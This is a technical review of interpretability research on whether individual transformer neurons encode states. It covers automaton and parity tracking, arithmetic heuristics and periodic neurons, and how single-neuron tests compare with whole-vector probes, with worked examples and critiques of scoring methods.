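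As a result, when the researchers replaced about 1% of the shortest-route model's turns with other legal turns, the share of valid routes fell from 99% to below 70%.

Zhang and colleagues adapted the two tests to compare neurons instead of continuations. Let N be the set of neurons active on one prompt and N′ the set active on another. If the prompts lead to the same state,

compression = |N ∩ N′| / |N ∪ N′|

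which is the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in either. If the prompts lead to different states,

distinction = 1 − |N ∩ N′| / |N ∪ N′|

Suppose one prompt activates neurons 4, 9 and 17, and another that leads to the same state activates 4, 9 and 20. They share two of the four neurons that either prompt activates, so compression is 0.5. If a third prompt leads to a different state and activates 9, 31 and 40, it shares one neuron out of five with the first prompt, so distinction is 0.8.

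Compression is the more informative of the two here. The model has to produce different outputs for different states to write the correct token. But it could produce the same output through different neurons for each pair of input and previous state, like a lookup table with a separate entry for each pair. High compression would rule this out.

The researchers report a single average of 0.991 across both measures for A₅, and 0.992 and 0.997 for the other two groups. They found the same pattern in a model with the larger GPT-2 design.

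The combined average is a poor measure of compression, because only about one in 60 pairs of prompts leads to the same state. If no two prompts ever shared an active neuron, compression would be 0 and distinction 1, and the average would still be about 0.983. If distinction were perfect, an average of 0.991 would correspond to compression of only about 0.46. The researchers also plotted the values for all pairs of prompts and describe them as nearly 1 throughout. If so, compression was high too, but a separate average would have shown this more clearly.

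### How an unselective neuron can get a perfect score

The classification has a more serious problem, which the three-position dial makes easy to see. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 1 for every pair. Its activation therefore carries no information about the state. Suppose also that its value vector gives logits of 0.2 for state 0, 0.9 for state 1 and 0.5 for state 2. Multiplying activations by logits gives these products:

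| | Previous state 0 | Previous state 1 | Previous state 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input 0 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Input 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Input 2 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.9 |

Three pairs lead to each state, so the procedure takes the three highest products. These are the three cells with 0.9, which are exactly the pairs that lead to state 1, so the neuron gets an F1 score of 1.

This happens because step 3 fills the grid of logits using the correct transition table. All pairs that lead to the same state already have the same logit, and multiplying by a constant positive activation doesn't change the order of the logits. So any neuron with the same positive activation everywhere gets a perfect score, as long as its value vector promotes one state's token more than the others.

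The activation doesn't have to be constant. If it varied between 0.8 and 1.2 for reasons unrelated to the state, the products for state 1 would be at least 0.72 and all the others at most 0.6, so the neuron would still score 1.

The chance value of 0.017 is therefore the wrong comparison, because it applies to pairs drawn at random, and a neuron with no information about the state can score anything up to 1. The threshold of 0.2 doesn't exclude such neurons either. For example, a neuron could be equally active for 12 of the 60 inputs, whatever the previous state, and silent for the rest. It would then be active for 12 of the pairs that lead to each state. If its value vector promoted five states most strongly, its top 60 products would be 12 pairs for each of them, and it would reach the threshold for all five.

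The score does exclude some neurons. On the dial, a neuron active only for input 1 would be active for the three pairs in that row. Those pairs lead to three different states, so the neuron would score 1/3 for each state, no better than random pairs.

The paper's other results show that this can't be the whole explanation. A neuron with constant positive activation would normally get a perfect score, but only 15.5% of the neurons in layer 11 did. So most neurons in that layer must vary with the input, though possibly in ways that have little to do with the state.

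A test that selects neurons by activation alone gives stronger evidence that activation depends on the state. For each state, the researchers took the K most active neurons and checked how many the classification had assigned to that state. In layer 11, precision was 0.797 and recall was 0.253. If every neuron had constant activation, the same K neurons would rank highest for every state. Each would belong to only one of the 60 states, so precision would average about 0.017, far below the observed value. The neurons most active for a state mostly have value vectors that promote that state's token.

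The researchers suggest that recall is low because different neurons are active for the same state at different steps, but the choice of K may explain most of the low recall. Precision and recall count the same correct neurons, so their ratio implies that a typical state was assigned about three times as many neurons as the researchers selected. Even with perfect precision, recall could have been at most about 0.32.

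The distinction results are also evidence that the neurons are selective. If the same neurons were active on every prompt, distinction would be 0, and the combined average would be about 0.017 instead of 0.991.

There is therefore good evidence that the most active neurons in layer 11 are linked to states. It is much less clear how many of the layer's neurons are linked to states, because the figures of 90.0% and 15.5% may include unselective ones. A researcher could find out by shuffling each neuron's activations among the 3,600 pairs, leaving its value vector unchanged, and rerunning the classification. The share of neurons still assigned to a state would be a proper chance level. No independent replication seems to have done this. He et al. used the same groups but did not examine individual neurons.

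### The state is also the next token

Even a perfectly selective neuron would be hard to interpret in this task, because the state after each update is also the token the model is about to write. A neuron that is active for q might represent that the state is q, or it might only help the model write "q".

Layer 11 is the last layer, so we would expect many of its neurons to promote particular tokens anyway. Geva and colleagues found such neurons in the upper layers of a model trained on ordinary text. A model trained only to copy symbols from a list could have 60 groups of neurons, one per symbol, without tracking anything.

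*Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level* (2026) describes the target in the A₅ task as a fixed readout of the state. In the version Zhang and colleagues used, the target is the state itself. The target and the state would differ if several states required the same output. For example, a model could read a series of turns of the dial and output only whether the dial ended at 0. States 1 and 2 would then require the same token, so a neuron that responded differently to them would have to be doing something other than promoting that token.

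Two of Zhang and colleagues' experiments partly separate the state from the next token. In one, they trained models on sequences in which some of the intermediate states were missing. Linear classifiers fitted to the residual stream at the final position recovered the next state and the two after it. According to the earlier version of the paper, later states became decodable in higher layers.

When the researchers suppressed the next state, the classifiers could no longer recover the one after it. The model therefore seems to have computed the later state from the earlier one, in successive layers. Mozer and colleagues argue that a transformer needs this arrangement if it builds each state from the previous one without writing the states down.

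The separation is incomplete, because in this training data any of the three states could be the next token. Some of what the classifiers found may reflect the model's uncertainty about which state to write. How the steps are skipped also seems to matter. He and colleagues trained models to write only every second state, or fewer, and none did better than guessing.

The experiment with corrupted steps gives clearer evidence. Zhang and colleagues trained a model on sequences in which the latest written state was wrong, and its accuracy on such sequences rose from 0.017 to 0.896. The model could not rely on the wrong state to get the next one right.

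Classifiers on the residual stream could decode the wrong state in every layer before the last. In the last layer, they recovered the correct next state with 0.943 accuracy and the true previous state with 0.379 accuracy. The researchers suggest that attention retrieves the true previous state from one position earlier, where the model had computed it as its prediction. When they blocked attention to that position in the last layer, accuracy for the next state fell from above 0.9 to nearly zero. The same block made little difference in a model trained without errors.

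In this model, information about the state seems to pass between positions through attention, even when the written token is wrong. But because the classifiers use the whole residual stream, the experiment doesn't show whether the neurons assigned to a state follow the true state or the written one.

The researchers also did not ablate individual neurons. Their patching experiments replaced the outputs of whole layers and attention heads. An active neuron in layer 11 adds its value vector almost directly to the model's output, so it must have some effect on the logits. But layer 11 has about 46 assigned neurons per state if each belongs to only one state, and removing one might not change any answers.

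### Longer sequences

A finite automaton works on inputs of any length. To see whether the model did too, the researchers trained it on sequences of up to 20 inputs and tested it on longer ones. They removed its positional embeddings, which encode each token's position, because the model hardly generalised to longer sequences with them.

| Number of inputs | 20 | 21 | 22 | 23 | 24 | 25 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
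| Transformer with written states | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.53 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.00 |
| LSTM | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Other work also suggests that transformers have trouble with longer sequences. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* divides state-tracking problems into four levels. It shows that even some problems on the second level, where programs overwrite variables, fall outside the class on which transformers are thought to generalise to longer inputs.

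The researchers again compared the most active neurons with the correct state, this time on these longer sequences. Precision and recall both fell sharply once the model had written more states than it had in training. On sequences slightly longer than those in training, precision recovered in the last few steps, which the researchers call a "U-turn". This recovery disappeared on sequences longer than about one and a half times the training length. The researchers suggest that activating the right neurons may not be the main obstacle.

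That would make sense, because the table of 3,600 pairs is the same at step 25 as at step 5, but the model has to use attention to find the right input in a longer list. If attention retrieves the wrong input, the late layers may combine it correctly with the previous state and activate the neurons for the wrong answer. Precision would then fall even though the neurons were working as before. Comparing the active neurons with the state the model writes, instead of the correct one, would help test this.

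## What do single neurons encode when pre-trained models calculate and reason?

Zhang and colleagues knew which states to look for because they had trained their model on puzzles with 60 of them. Researchers have no such list for a pre-trained model, which is trained on a large body of ordinary text. Arithmetic is a good place to start because they can calculate any property of the numbers and the answer and check whether a neuron's activation follows it. The neurons that matter for arithmetic mostly seem to match parts of the answer, such as its last digit or rough size. In longer reasoning, researchers have found neurons that help predict whether the final answer will be right, but have rarely matched a neuron to an intermediate result.

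### Finding the neurons behind "226 − 68 ="

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. Most of the detailed results come from Llama3-8B. They used short prompts such as "226 − 68 =", with numbers small enough that the answer is a single token, so the model has to produce 158 in one pass without writing out any steps.

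The researchers first looked for the circuit, a small part of the model that does most of the calculation. They patched in activations from other prompts, such as "21 + 17 =", one attention head or feed-forward layer at a time. A few attention heads copy the two numbers and the operator to the final position, where the feed-forward layers in the second half of the model produce the answer. Linear probes could recover the answer accurately only at that position, from layer 16 onwards.

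To test the circuit, they replaced everything outside it with its average activation. Their score, S, was the correct answer's logit divided by the highest logit of any token, and they calculated

faithfulness = (S with only the circuit − S with nothing) / (S with the whole model − S with nothing)

where "nothing" means that every component has its average activation. The result was 0.96 on average, ranging from 0.90 for multiplication to 0.98 for subtraction. This doesn't mean that the circuit alone gets 96% of answers right. The score can be high even if a wrong number's logit is slightly above the correct one's.

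The researchers then patched the neurons in the later layers one at a time. Few had a large effect, and the important neurons differed between operations, so the researchers analysed each operation separately. Keeping 200 neurons per layer, about 1.5% of the total, and averaging the others still gave high faithfulness. That is 3,200 neurons per operation across 16 layers.

### How partial patterns add up to 158

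The researchers plotted the activation of each of these neurons for every pair of numbers. Neuron 12,439 in layer 24, for example, was highly active when the answer to a subtraction was between 150 and 180, and it promoted the tokens for those answers. The researchers sorted the patterns into five types, which they call heuristics.

| Type | Example of when a neuron is active |
|---|---|
| Range | The answer is between 150 and 180 |
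| Remainder | The answer is a multiple of 8 |
| Digits | The answer has 6 as its tens digit |
| Identical numbers | Both numbers are the same |
| Several results | The answer to a division is one of two to four unrelated numbers |

Some neurons respond to only one of the two numbers, for instance by activating when it is even. Their value vectors often don't promote plausible answers, and the researchers think these neurons provide information to later layers.

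Several patterns together can identify 158, although no single one does. Suppose one neuron promotes every number from 150 to 180, another promotes numbers ending in 8, and a third promotes numbers that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. If each adds 1 to the logits of the tokens it promotes, the totals are as follows.

| Token | From 150 to 180 | Ends in 8 | Remainder of 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
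| 158 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 168 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 155 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 128 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Only 158 fits all three patterns, so it gets the highest logit. The real model uses many more neurons, whose contributions vary in size. Nikankin and colleagues call this method a "bag of heuristics" because the model adds up the contributions of many separate rules. They argue that it is neither a general algorithm nor a memorised table of answers.

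They classified 91% of the 3,200 neurons for each operation as fitting at least one pattern. A neuron fits if its top prompts overlap by at least 60% with the prompts that the pattern predicts. The 91% figure may be too high, partly because the score for patterns in the answer also lets a neuron qualify on its value vector alone, even if it is equally active on every prompt. Zhang and colleagues adapted their score from this one.

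The other reason is that some patterns are very broad. About half of all prompts have an even first number, so a neuron with random activations would have an overlap of about 50% with that pattern. A neuron only slightly more active for even numbers could reach the threshold.

### What happens when the neurons are removed

In one of two ablation experiments, the researchers removed all the neurons of one pattern and tested the model on 100 prompts that fitted the pattern and 100 that didn't. Accuracy usually fell more on the prompts that fitted, where it dropped by an average of 29 points from 95%.

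The model therefore still answered about two-thirds of these prompts correctly. One reason is that several patterns support each answer. In the example above, removing the neuron for 150 to 180 reduces the total for 158 to 2, the same as the total for 128, but any other neuron that favours 158 would break the tie. Another reason is that some neurons are inactive on prompts that fit their pattern, so removing them doesn't affect the answers to those prompts. The incomplete drop implies that the model uses these neurons but usually doesn't depend on any one pattern.

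In the other experiment, they chose neurons separately for each prompt. For "226 − 68 =", for example, they removed neurons whose patterns fit 226, 68 or 158. This reduced accuracy much more than removing the same number of neurons with patterns that didn't fit. When they repeated the experiment on Pythia-6.9B at various stages of its training, removing 25 fitting neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every stage.

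The patterns therefore help predict which neurons matter for which calculation. But the classification favours neurons whose value vectors promote the correct answer, and removing those neurons would lower the answer's logit even if they were equally active on every prompt. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that the model uses these neurons than that each one is active only when its pattern applies.

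The patterns explain the model's mistakes less well. In a sample of 50 correct and 50 incorrect answers, more neurons on average fitted the prompts that the model got wrong, although the researchers had expected that it might fail when too few neurons fitted a prompt. The neurons' total contribution to the correct answer's logit was only slightly lower for the prompts it got wrong.

### Describing neurons with periodic functions

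Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, give a different account. They studied how GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B add numbers from 0 to 99, and examined the neurons mainly in GPT-J. They found that the residual stream represents a number partly by its position on several circles, with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. On the circle with period 10, for instance, 3, 13 and 23 are all at the same point. The representation also has a component that increases steadily with the number.

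They used a gradient-based estimate to rank the neurons by their effect on the answer. When they kept the top 1% (4,587 neurons) and replaced the others with their averages, the model still answered 80% of prompts correctly. They then described each neuron's value just before the nonlinearity, for the sum a + b, as

N(a, b) = Σₜ [ cₜ t + Σ_T c_{T,t} cos(2π(t − d_{T,t}) / T) ]

Here t stands for a, b and a + b in turn, and T for the periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. The values of c set how strong each term is, and the values of d set where each wave peaks. The formula has 27 adjustable numbers per neuron to describe its values on 10,000 sums, too few to store each value separately. When the researchers replaced the real values in the model with the fitted ones, it kept about 75% of its performance.

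The neurons in layers 14 to 18 depended mostly on a and b separately, while those from layer 19 on depended more on a + b and affected the output more directly. The researchers conclude that the model first builds a representation of the sum and then converts it into a token. But they could not isolate how the model combines a and b.

This account explains some of GPT-J's mistakes. When GPT-J gave a wrong number, it was 10 too low in 45.7% of cases and 10 too high in 27.9%. The researchers point out that the model's final logits repeat with a period of 10, so the model also strongly promotes the numbers 10 above and below the correct answer. Mistakes in carrying a 1 from the units column to the tens could also produce such errors, but answers that were 10 too low were no more likely when the units digits added up to more than 10.

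### Do the two accounts conflict?

Nikankin and colleagues could often be describing the same neurons as Kantamneni and Tegmark. Suppose a neuron's value before the nonlinearity is a wave with period 10 that peaks at sums ending in 8. The value is 1 for a sum of 68, 0.81 for 67 or 69, and −1 for 63. If the nonlinearity sets everything below 0.9 to zero, the neuron is active only for sums ending in 8. Kantamneni and Tegmark would describe the wave before the nonlinearity, while Nikankin and colleagues would describe the digit pattern after it. Similarly, a wave with period 2 could produce a neuron that is active for even sums, and a wave with period 100 could produce one that is active for a range of sums.

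The periodic account also helps explain how a neuron can respond to the last digit of an answer that the model hasn't written yet. The neuron's input must already combine the two numbers, and a point on a circle with period 10 would do that.

But not every neuron's pattern can be described using waves with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100 and a steadily increasing component. Nikankin and colleagues found a neuron that responds to subtractions whose answer is a multiple of 8. The waves have the same values at 8 and 108, but only 8 is a multiple of 8. The increasing component differs between the two numbers, but it can't pick out multiples of 8.

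The evidence also comes from different models and sums. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that their account fitted Llama3.1-8B less well than GPT-J. They note that the addition neurons Nikankin and colleagues identified in Llama3-8B look different from those in GPT-J, and suggest that Llama may use additional methods because of its gated feed-forward layers. GPT-J answered 80.5% of Kantamneni and Tegmark's two-digit additions correctly, but only 23% of the additions in Nikankin and colleagues' study, which used numbers up to 300 and gave no instructions. A fairer comparison would fit both descriptions to the same neurons on the same sums, then test which better predicts the neurons' activations on other sums.

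Researchers disagree about whether the model follows an algorithm. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) divides earlier research on arithmetic into an algorithmic and a heuristic camp. Kantamneni and Tegmark's evidence for an algorithm is that the layers seem to work in order, with the earlier ones constructing the sum and the later ones reading it. The ablations by Nikankin and colleagues don't test this ordering, because they remove neurons from all the later layers at once.

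Different models may also learn different methods. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports that several strategies are possible when models learn addition from scratch with each answer as a single token, and that the resulting number representations depend on the optimizer, the algorithm that adjusts the weights.

### The same calculation in symbols, words and code

A neuron that matches a property of the answer should do so however the question is worded. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) tested this on Llama-3-8B, Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3.2-1B. They presented the same calculations as symbols, as Python code and as word problems. For each format and operation, they took 100 prompts the model had answered correctly and ranked the late-layer neurons by their effect on the answer at the final position. They then looked for neurons that ranked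 highly in all three formats.

The overlap was greatest among the top 50 to 100 neurons per layer. Keeping only the shared neurons in the late layers preserved nearly all of Llama-3-8B's performance on addition and subtraction once the circuits included roughly 100 to 500 neurons per layer. Multiplication and division needed more neurons. Removing the shared neurons made performance decline rapidly, while removing the same number of random neurons had little effect.

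The researchers also looked at calculations that the model got right in one format but wrong in another. Llama-3-8B, for example, solved 96.9% of multiplications written as code but only 75.4% of those written in symbols. The researchers copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one, which corrected over 97% of errors in addition and subtraction and 80–85% in multiplication. Copying the activations of random neurons corrected almost none.

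They conclude that the failures come from different activations in a shared circuit, not from separate circuits. But both runs had the same correct answer, and the neurons came from layers that promote the answer directly. Copying the neurons' activations may have inserted the answer, even if the original failure happened much earlier. The result is good evidence that these neurons can determine the output, but weaker evidence about why the model failed.

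The researchers also used the classification from Nikankin and colleagues to check whether each shared neuron kept its pattern across the three formats. A neuron can belong to several families of patterns, so they measured how often its families were identical in all three formats and how much the families overlapped.

| Operation | Exactly the same families | Average overlap across all three formats |
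|---|---|---|
| Addition | 53.9% | 0.75 |
| Subtraction | 23.5% | 0.62 |
| Multiplication | 20.1% | 0.65 |
| Division | 24.8% | 0.54 |
| Average | 30.6% | 0.64 |

The overlap is the number of families a neuron has in all three formats, divided by the number it has in at least one. All the overlaps were well above chance, and Naganna and colleagues describe arithmetic as "largely form-invariant" at the level of neurons. However, fewer than a third of the shared neurons had exactly the same families in all three formats.

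Some of the overlap may also come from the method. For patterns in the answer, the classification uses the neuron's value vector, which is part of the model's weights and so is the same in every format. A neuron could keep its label even if its activations changed considerably. These patterns made up nearly four-fifths of the labels for additions in symbols. There is stronger evidence that the same neurons matter in all three formats than that they do the same thing in each.

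### Predicting success in long reasoning traces

Arithmetic prompts like these have only one step. In *Identifying and Transferring Reasoning-Critical Neurons*, Dong, Yan and colleagues (2026) studied models that write long chains of thought on maths competition problems. They trained probes on the neuron activations at the last token to predict whether the answer was correct. The probes had an AUC between 0.67 and 0.76, depending on the model and the competition, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

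The researchers sampled correct and incorrect attempts at the same problem and averaged each neuron's activation over the whole attempt. They chose neurons whose average was positive for correct attempts and negative for incorrect ones, or the reverse, and ranked them by the size of the difference. When a separate classifier predicted that the model would fail, they steered it by shifting these neurons' activations toward values typical of correct attempts.

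This raised the accuracy of Qwen3-1.7B from 47.8% to 60.9% on problems from the 2024 AIME, an American maths competition, and from 40.9% to 54.5% on those from 2025. Steering random neurons reduced accuracy on both. Judging by these percentages, the two test sets appear to have had only 23 and 22 problems, so each gain was three more correct answers. On GSM8K, a much larger set of school maths problems, accuracy rose by only 0.8 points.

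Even if these neurons affect success, they may not encode an intermediate state. Suppose a model has to calculate 226 − 68 + 15. The correct state after the first step is 158. If the model mistakenly gets 148, the activation of a neuron that tracks its running total should correspond to 148, whether or not the final answer is right. A neuron that predicts success could have the same activation for 158 here as for 12 in another problem, perhaps because it reflects the model's confidence or how repetitive its reasoning is.

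The way the researchers chose the neurons makes it hard to find a state, because each attempt has only one label, "correct" or "incorrect", and averaging over the whole attempt hides any state that changes along the way. The neurons they found on AIME problems also slightly improved the model's results on most of the coding tests, which would be surprising if the neurons represented particular numbers.

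The difference is even clearer in the classifier that decided when to steer. It predicted success on AIME with an AUROC of 0.83 using only activations from the prompt, so a model's activations can indicate whether it is likely to succeed before it has written any intermediate results.

Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *NeuReasoner*, looked for failures within individual steps. Their "neurons" include attention heads as well as feed-forward neurons. In one middle layer, they found units whose activations spiked during steps with calculation errors, and others that fluctuated regularly when the model kept repeating the same reasoning. These patterns locate reasoning failures more precisely, but the spike doesn't show which number the model calculated or should have calculated.

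### Neurons for named intermediate results

Few studies match single feed-forward neurons to named intermediate results in multi-step reasoning by pre-trained models. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey on multi-step reasoning, describes evidence that models compute intermediate results layer by layer, but this evidence mostly concerns layers and whole hidden vectors.

*Beyond the Readout* (2026) identifies directions in a model's hidden vector that represent the number the model is calculating. Changing the vector along these directions while the model wrote one digit of an answer had little effect on that digit but influenced the next one. *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026) labels the tokens in written solutions by their role. One role is the result of a step, such as the 13 in "16 − 3 = 13". A neuron study would need similar labels, but that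 paper intervenes on hidden states.

A carried 1 in addition is another clearly defined intermediate result. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) reports an intervention on a set of directions meant to represent carrying. The results didn't support a simple causal account, though the researchers note that the information could still be somewhere in the network.

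Existing neuron-level work concerns facts more than calculations. Arora and colleagues found a group of neurons linked to Texas when Llama answers a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) describes a test on small Qwen3, Llama and Gemma models, using two-step questions. In one example, the intermediate answer is "Simba" and the final answer is "Scar". The test changes the activations of selected neurons at the last position and measures how far the model's preference shifts from "Scar" toward "Simba".

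A shift would show that the neurons help the model rank the final answer above the intermediate one. It wouldn't show that any of them represents Simba, because a neuron that only promotes "Scar" would have the same effect. To test whether a neuron represents Simba, a researcher would have to check whether it is also active on questions with a different final answer where Simba is still the intermediate one.

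The arithmetic studies suggest looking for neurons that respond to partial patterns in numbers. If pre-trained models represent running totals the same way as final answers, there may be no neuron for 158, but there could be one that is active whenever the total is between 150 and 180, and another that is active whenever it ends in 8.

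## What can a test of single neurons show that a probe of the whole hidden vector cannot?

A probe that reads a whole hidden vector can combine thousands of numbers, so it may work out a state, such as parity, that the model never computed. A test of one neuron reads only one number, so it can't work out the state by combining several.

### A probe that does the model's work

A model that tracks parity has to combine the parity so far, p, with the next input, x. If p is 0 for "even" and 1 for "odd", the new parity is the exclusive-or of p and x, which is 1 when exactly one of them is 1.

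Suppose a hidden vector stores p in one coordinate and x in another, but the model hasn't combined them. A probe with its own small hidden layer can calculate ReLU(p − x) + ReLU(x − p), which is 1 when p and x differ and 0 when they are equal. The probe would then recover the new parity perfectly, even though the model never computed it.

A linear probe can't tell whether p + x is odd when p and x are each 0 or 1. It answers "odd" when w₁p + w₂x + c is above zero. For it to be right when only one of the two is 1, w₁ + c and w₂ + c must both be above zero, so their sum, w₁ + w₂ + 2c, must be too. For it to be right when both are 0 or both are 1, c and w₁ + w₂ + c must each be zero or less, so the same sum must be zero or less. No weights satisfy both conditions, and the best linear probe gets three of the four cases right.

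A linear probe can show that the model computed a state only if the probe could not have calculated that state itself from other values in the vector. Suppose the vector stores two bits, p and x, in separate coordinates, and a neuron writes its activation, m, to a third. If m is 1 when both bits are 1 and 0 otherwise, the probe can calculate p + x − 2m, which is the XOR of p and x, although the neuron computes only their AND.

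| p | x | m | p + x − 2m | New parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The probe is right every time, but the model has only computed whether both numbers are 1.

Now suppose a researcher finds a single neuron that is active exactly when p and x differ. If the match holds on new data, it isn't a coincidence from searching thousands of neurons. The model has then computed the new parity itself, because the probe only had to set a threshold on the neuron's activation.

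A ReLU neuron has the same limitation as the linear probe, because it also applies a threshold to a weighted sum. It could match the new parity only if an earlier layer had already computed part of it, such as m. A SwiGLU neuron can match the parity without that earlier step because it multiplies two weighted sums. If both sums are p − x, its activation is about 0.73 when only p is 1, about 0.27 when only x is 1, and 0 otherwise.

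### How well the advantages of neurons hold up

A one-neuron probe can learn much less than a probe of the whole hidden vector. In *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, Liang and Pan (2026) trained linear probes, each with 12,800 weights, to decode one of 50 states from a 256-dimensional vector. Fifty one-neuron probes, one per state, would have 100 adjustable parameters in total.

Control tasks don't remove this advantage. A probe that calculates p + x − 2m would succeed on real labels and fail on shuffled ones, so it would pass the usual test for memorising. Passing shows that the vector contains information about parity, but not that the model itself has combined p, x and m.

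A neuron also locates a state more exactly. A probe can narrow a state down to a layer and a token position, but the residual stream there contains everything that earlier layers have added. A neuron's activation comes from one layer, though the neuron may only detect a state that was already available before that layer.

Testing single neurons can help establish which states a model treats separately. In some of the models that Li and colleagues trained to shuffle three objects, the hidden vector represented each of the six possible orders by two separate features: whether the order takes an even or odd number of swaps to reach, and which of three clusters it belongs to. A linear probe could still pick out the order ABC by giving one point for "even" and two points for ABC's cluster, since only ABC would score three. The probe's success wouldn't show that the model has a separate feature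 for ABC. A neuron that was active for all three even orders would reveal the even-or-odd feature. But Li and colleagues found both features without testing any neurons, by plotting the hidden vectors.

Another advantage is that a neuron's weights, unlike a probe's, are part of the model, so they show what the model itself reads and writes. Researchers often still need a probe to interpret them. For example, a neuron's value vector has no obvious meaning on its own, but if it points in the direction that a probe uses for "odd", the neuron pushes the model's representation toward "odd".

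Whole-vector methods also provide a definite target for intervention, so having one is the weakest argument for testing neurons. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* reports that rotating one hidden vector in LLaMA 3.1 8B before the model answered each question raised average accuracy across 25 tasks from 46% to 85%. The researchers built a separate direction for each question from the hidden vectors in the model's own chain of thought, using the correct answer to sort them into helpful and unhelpful ones. A single average direction for each task left accuracy at 46%. Rotating the vector changes everything it encodes, which is a much larger target than one neuron, so the improvement doesn't identify an intermediate state.

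### What a neuron test can miss

A model can compute the new parity even if no single neuron matches it. Suppose one ReLU neuron computes p − x and another computes x − p, and both have the same value vector. Together they write the new parity to the residual stream, where a linear probe will find it. But each neuron is active in only half of the "odd" cases, so its F1 is no better than always answering "odd" would get. A researcher who tested neurons one at a time could wrongly conclude that the model doesn't compute parity.

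Whole-vector probes are also usually more accurate. A one-neuron probe is a linear probe with every weight but one set to zero, so a linear probe on all of a layer's neurons can fit the training data at least as well. With enough data, it will usually do better on new examples. The difference matters most for properties such as the truth of a statement, which Gurnee and colleagues could not decode from a small set of neurons.

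Whole-vector probes also make layers easier to compare. Each feed-forward layer has its own neurons, and neuron 421 in one layer has no particular connection to neuron 421 in the next. But all the layers add to the same residual stream, so a researcher can train the same kind of probe after each one and see where a state first becomes decodable.

### Two ways to track a shuffle

Li and colleagues used such a comparison to work out how transformers track shuffled objects. They generated a million sequences of 100 moves, for three objects and for five, and trained models to predict the arrangement after each move. Most of the detailed results come from Pythia-160M, a small pre-trained model with 12 layers.

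A model could apply one move per layer, or it could combine the moves in groups. With eight moves, the first layer would combine neighbouring pairs, the second would combine the pairs into groups of four, and the third would combine the two groups of four. Probe results should differ between the two methods, and the table shows how many of the eight arrangements a probe should be able to decode.

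| After layer | One move at a time | In groups |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 4 | 8 |

For 100 moves, the first method would need 99 layers and the second only seven.

The researchers checked the probe results with activation patching. They took two sequences that differed only in the first move, ran the model on one, and replaced the hidden vectors at the first few positions with those from the other. In early layers, replacing a short stretch of positions was enough to change the final answer. In later layers, the stretch had to be longer because information about the first move had already reached positions further along. Under the grouping method, the required length should double with each layer.

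Both tests suggested that the models used grouping, but the models fell into two types. One type worked out the whole arrangement by grouping. The other first computed the parity of the swaps (whether their total number was even or odd), then used grouping for the rest. In models of this second type trained on three objects, probes at about the second layer gave the correct arrangement a probability of one-third. We would expect this if the model had computed only the parity by then, because three of the six arrangements have each parity. Some attention heads in the early layers also focused on moves that change the parity. In one model, the head that favoured those moves most did so at 90.1% of the sequence lengths tested, compared with 3.3% for the top head in a model of the other type.

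Which method a model learned could depend on something as minor as the order of the training data. Models that used only grouping generally did better on longer sequences. Training a model to predict parity first could also push it toward the parity method.

A neuron in the last layer that matched the final arrangement would not distinguish the two types. In the middle layers, a test that labels each position with the current arrangement could find no matching neurons. After two layers of grouping, the vector at the eighth move holds the combined effect of only the last four moves. To find matching neurons, a researcher would have to label each position with the combined effect of the last two, four or eight moves.

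This also affects what it means for the model to carry a state, because grouping passes combined moves from layer to layer and produces the current arrangement only when a group reaches back to the start. Li and colleagues stress that a model using a given method must show the patterns they looked for with that method, but that finding those patterns doesn't prove the model uses it.

### A state that stays decodable after it stops mattering

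Liang and Pan studied a model that reasons in continuous vectors instead of words. They used CODI, a method that trains one network both to write out its intermediate results and to answer without writing them. In the second case, the network produces six hidden vectors, or latent steps, before its answer.

The task is to start with the first number, then repeatedly multiply by the next number, add 1, and keep the remainder after dividing by 50. For 3, 7 and 4, the intermediate state is 3 × 7 + 1 = 22. The next step gives 22 × 4 + 1 = 89, which leaves a remainder of 39, the answer.

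For problems with three numbers, linear probes could decode the intermediate state almost perfectly at all six latent steps. The researchers then paired problems that had the same last number but different intermediate states, and copied the hidden vector at one position from one problem into the other. They measured how often the model switched to the answer to the problem the vector came from.

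| Position | Switched to the other answer |
|---|---|
| Marker before the latent steps | 90.1% |
| Step 1 | 80.1% |
| Step 2 | 71.5% |
| Step 5 | 0.5% |
| Step 6 | 0% |

The probes did not show this decline. But a swap with no effect doesn't mean that the model can't use the state at that position. In another experiment, blocking attention from the answer position to all the latent steps and the markers around them reduced accuracy to 3.8%. Accuracy was 47% with only step 5 available and 97% with only step 2. The later copies of the state therefore seem at least partly usable, but the model normally has other copies to rely on.

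With four or more updates, usually only the last one or two intermediate states were decodable, even in problems with 31 updates. Liang and Pan's explanation is that many updates discard information about earlier states. For example, multiplying by 10 and taking the remainder after dividing by 50 leaves only five possible results, so most of the information about the previous state is lost. Of the 49 possible multipliers, 29 merge some states in this way. With a prime divisor such as 41, no update merged states, so the whole history mattered. Accuracy fell sharply, and even the last intermediate state was no longer decodable.

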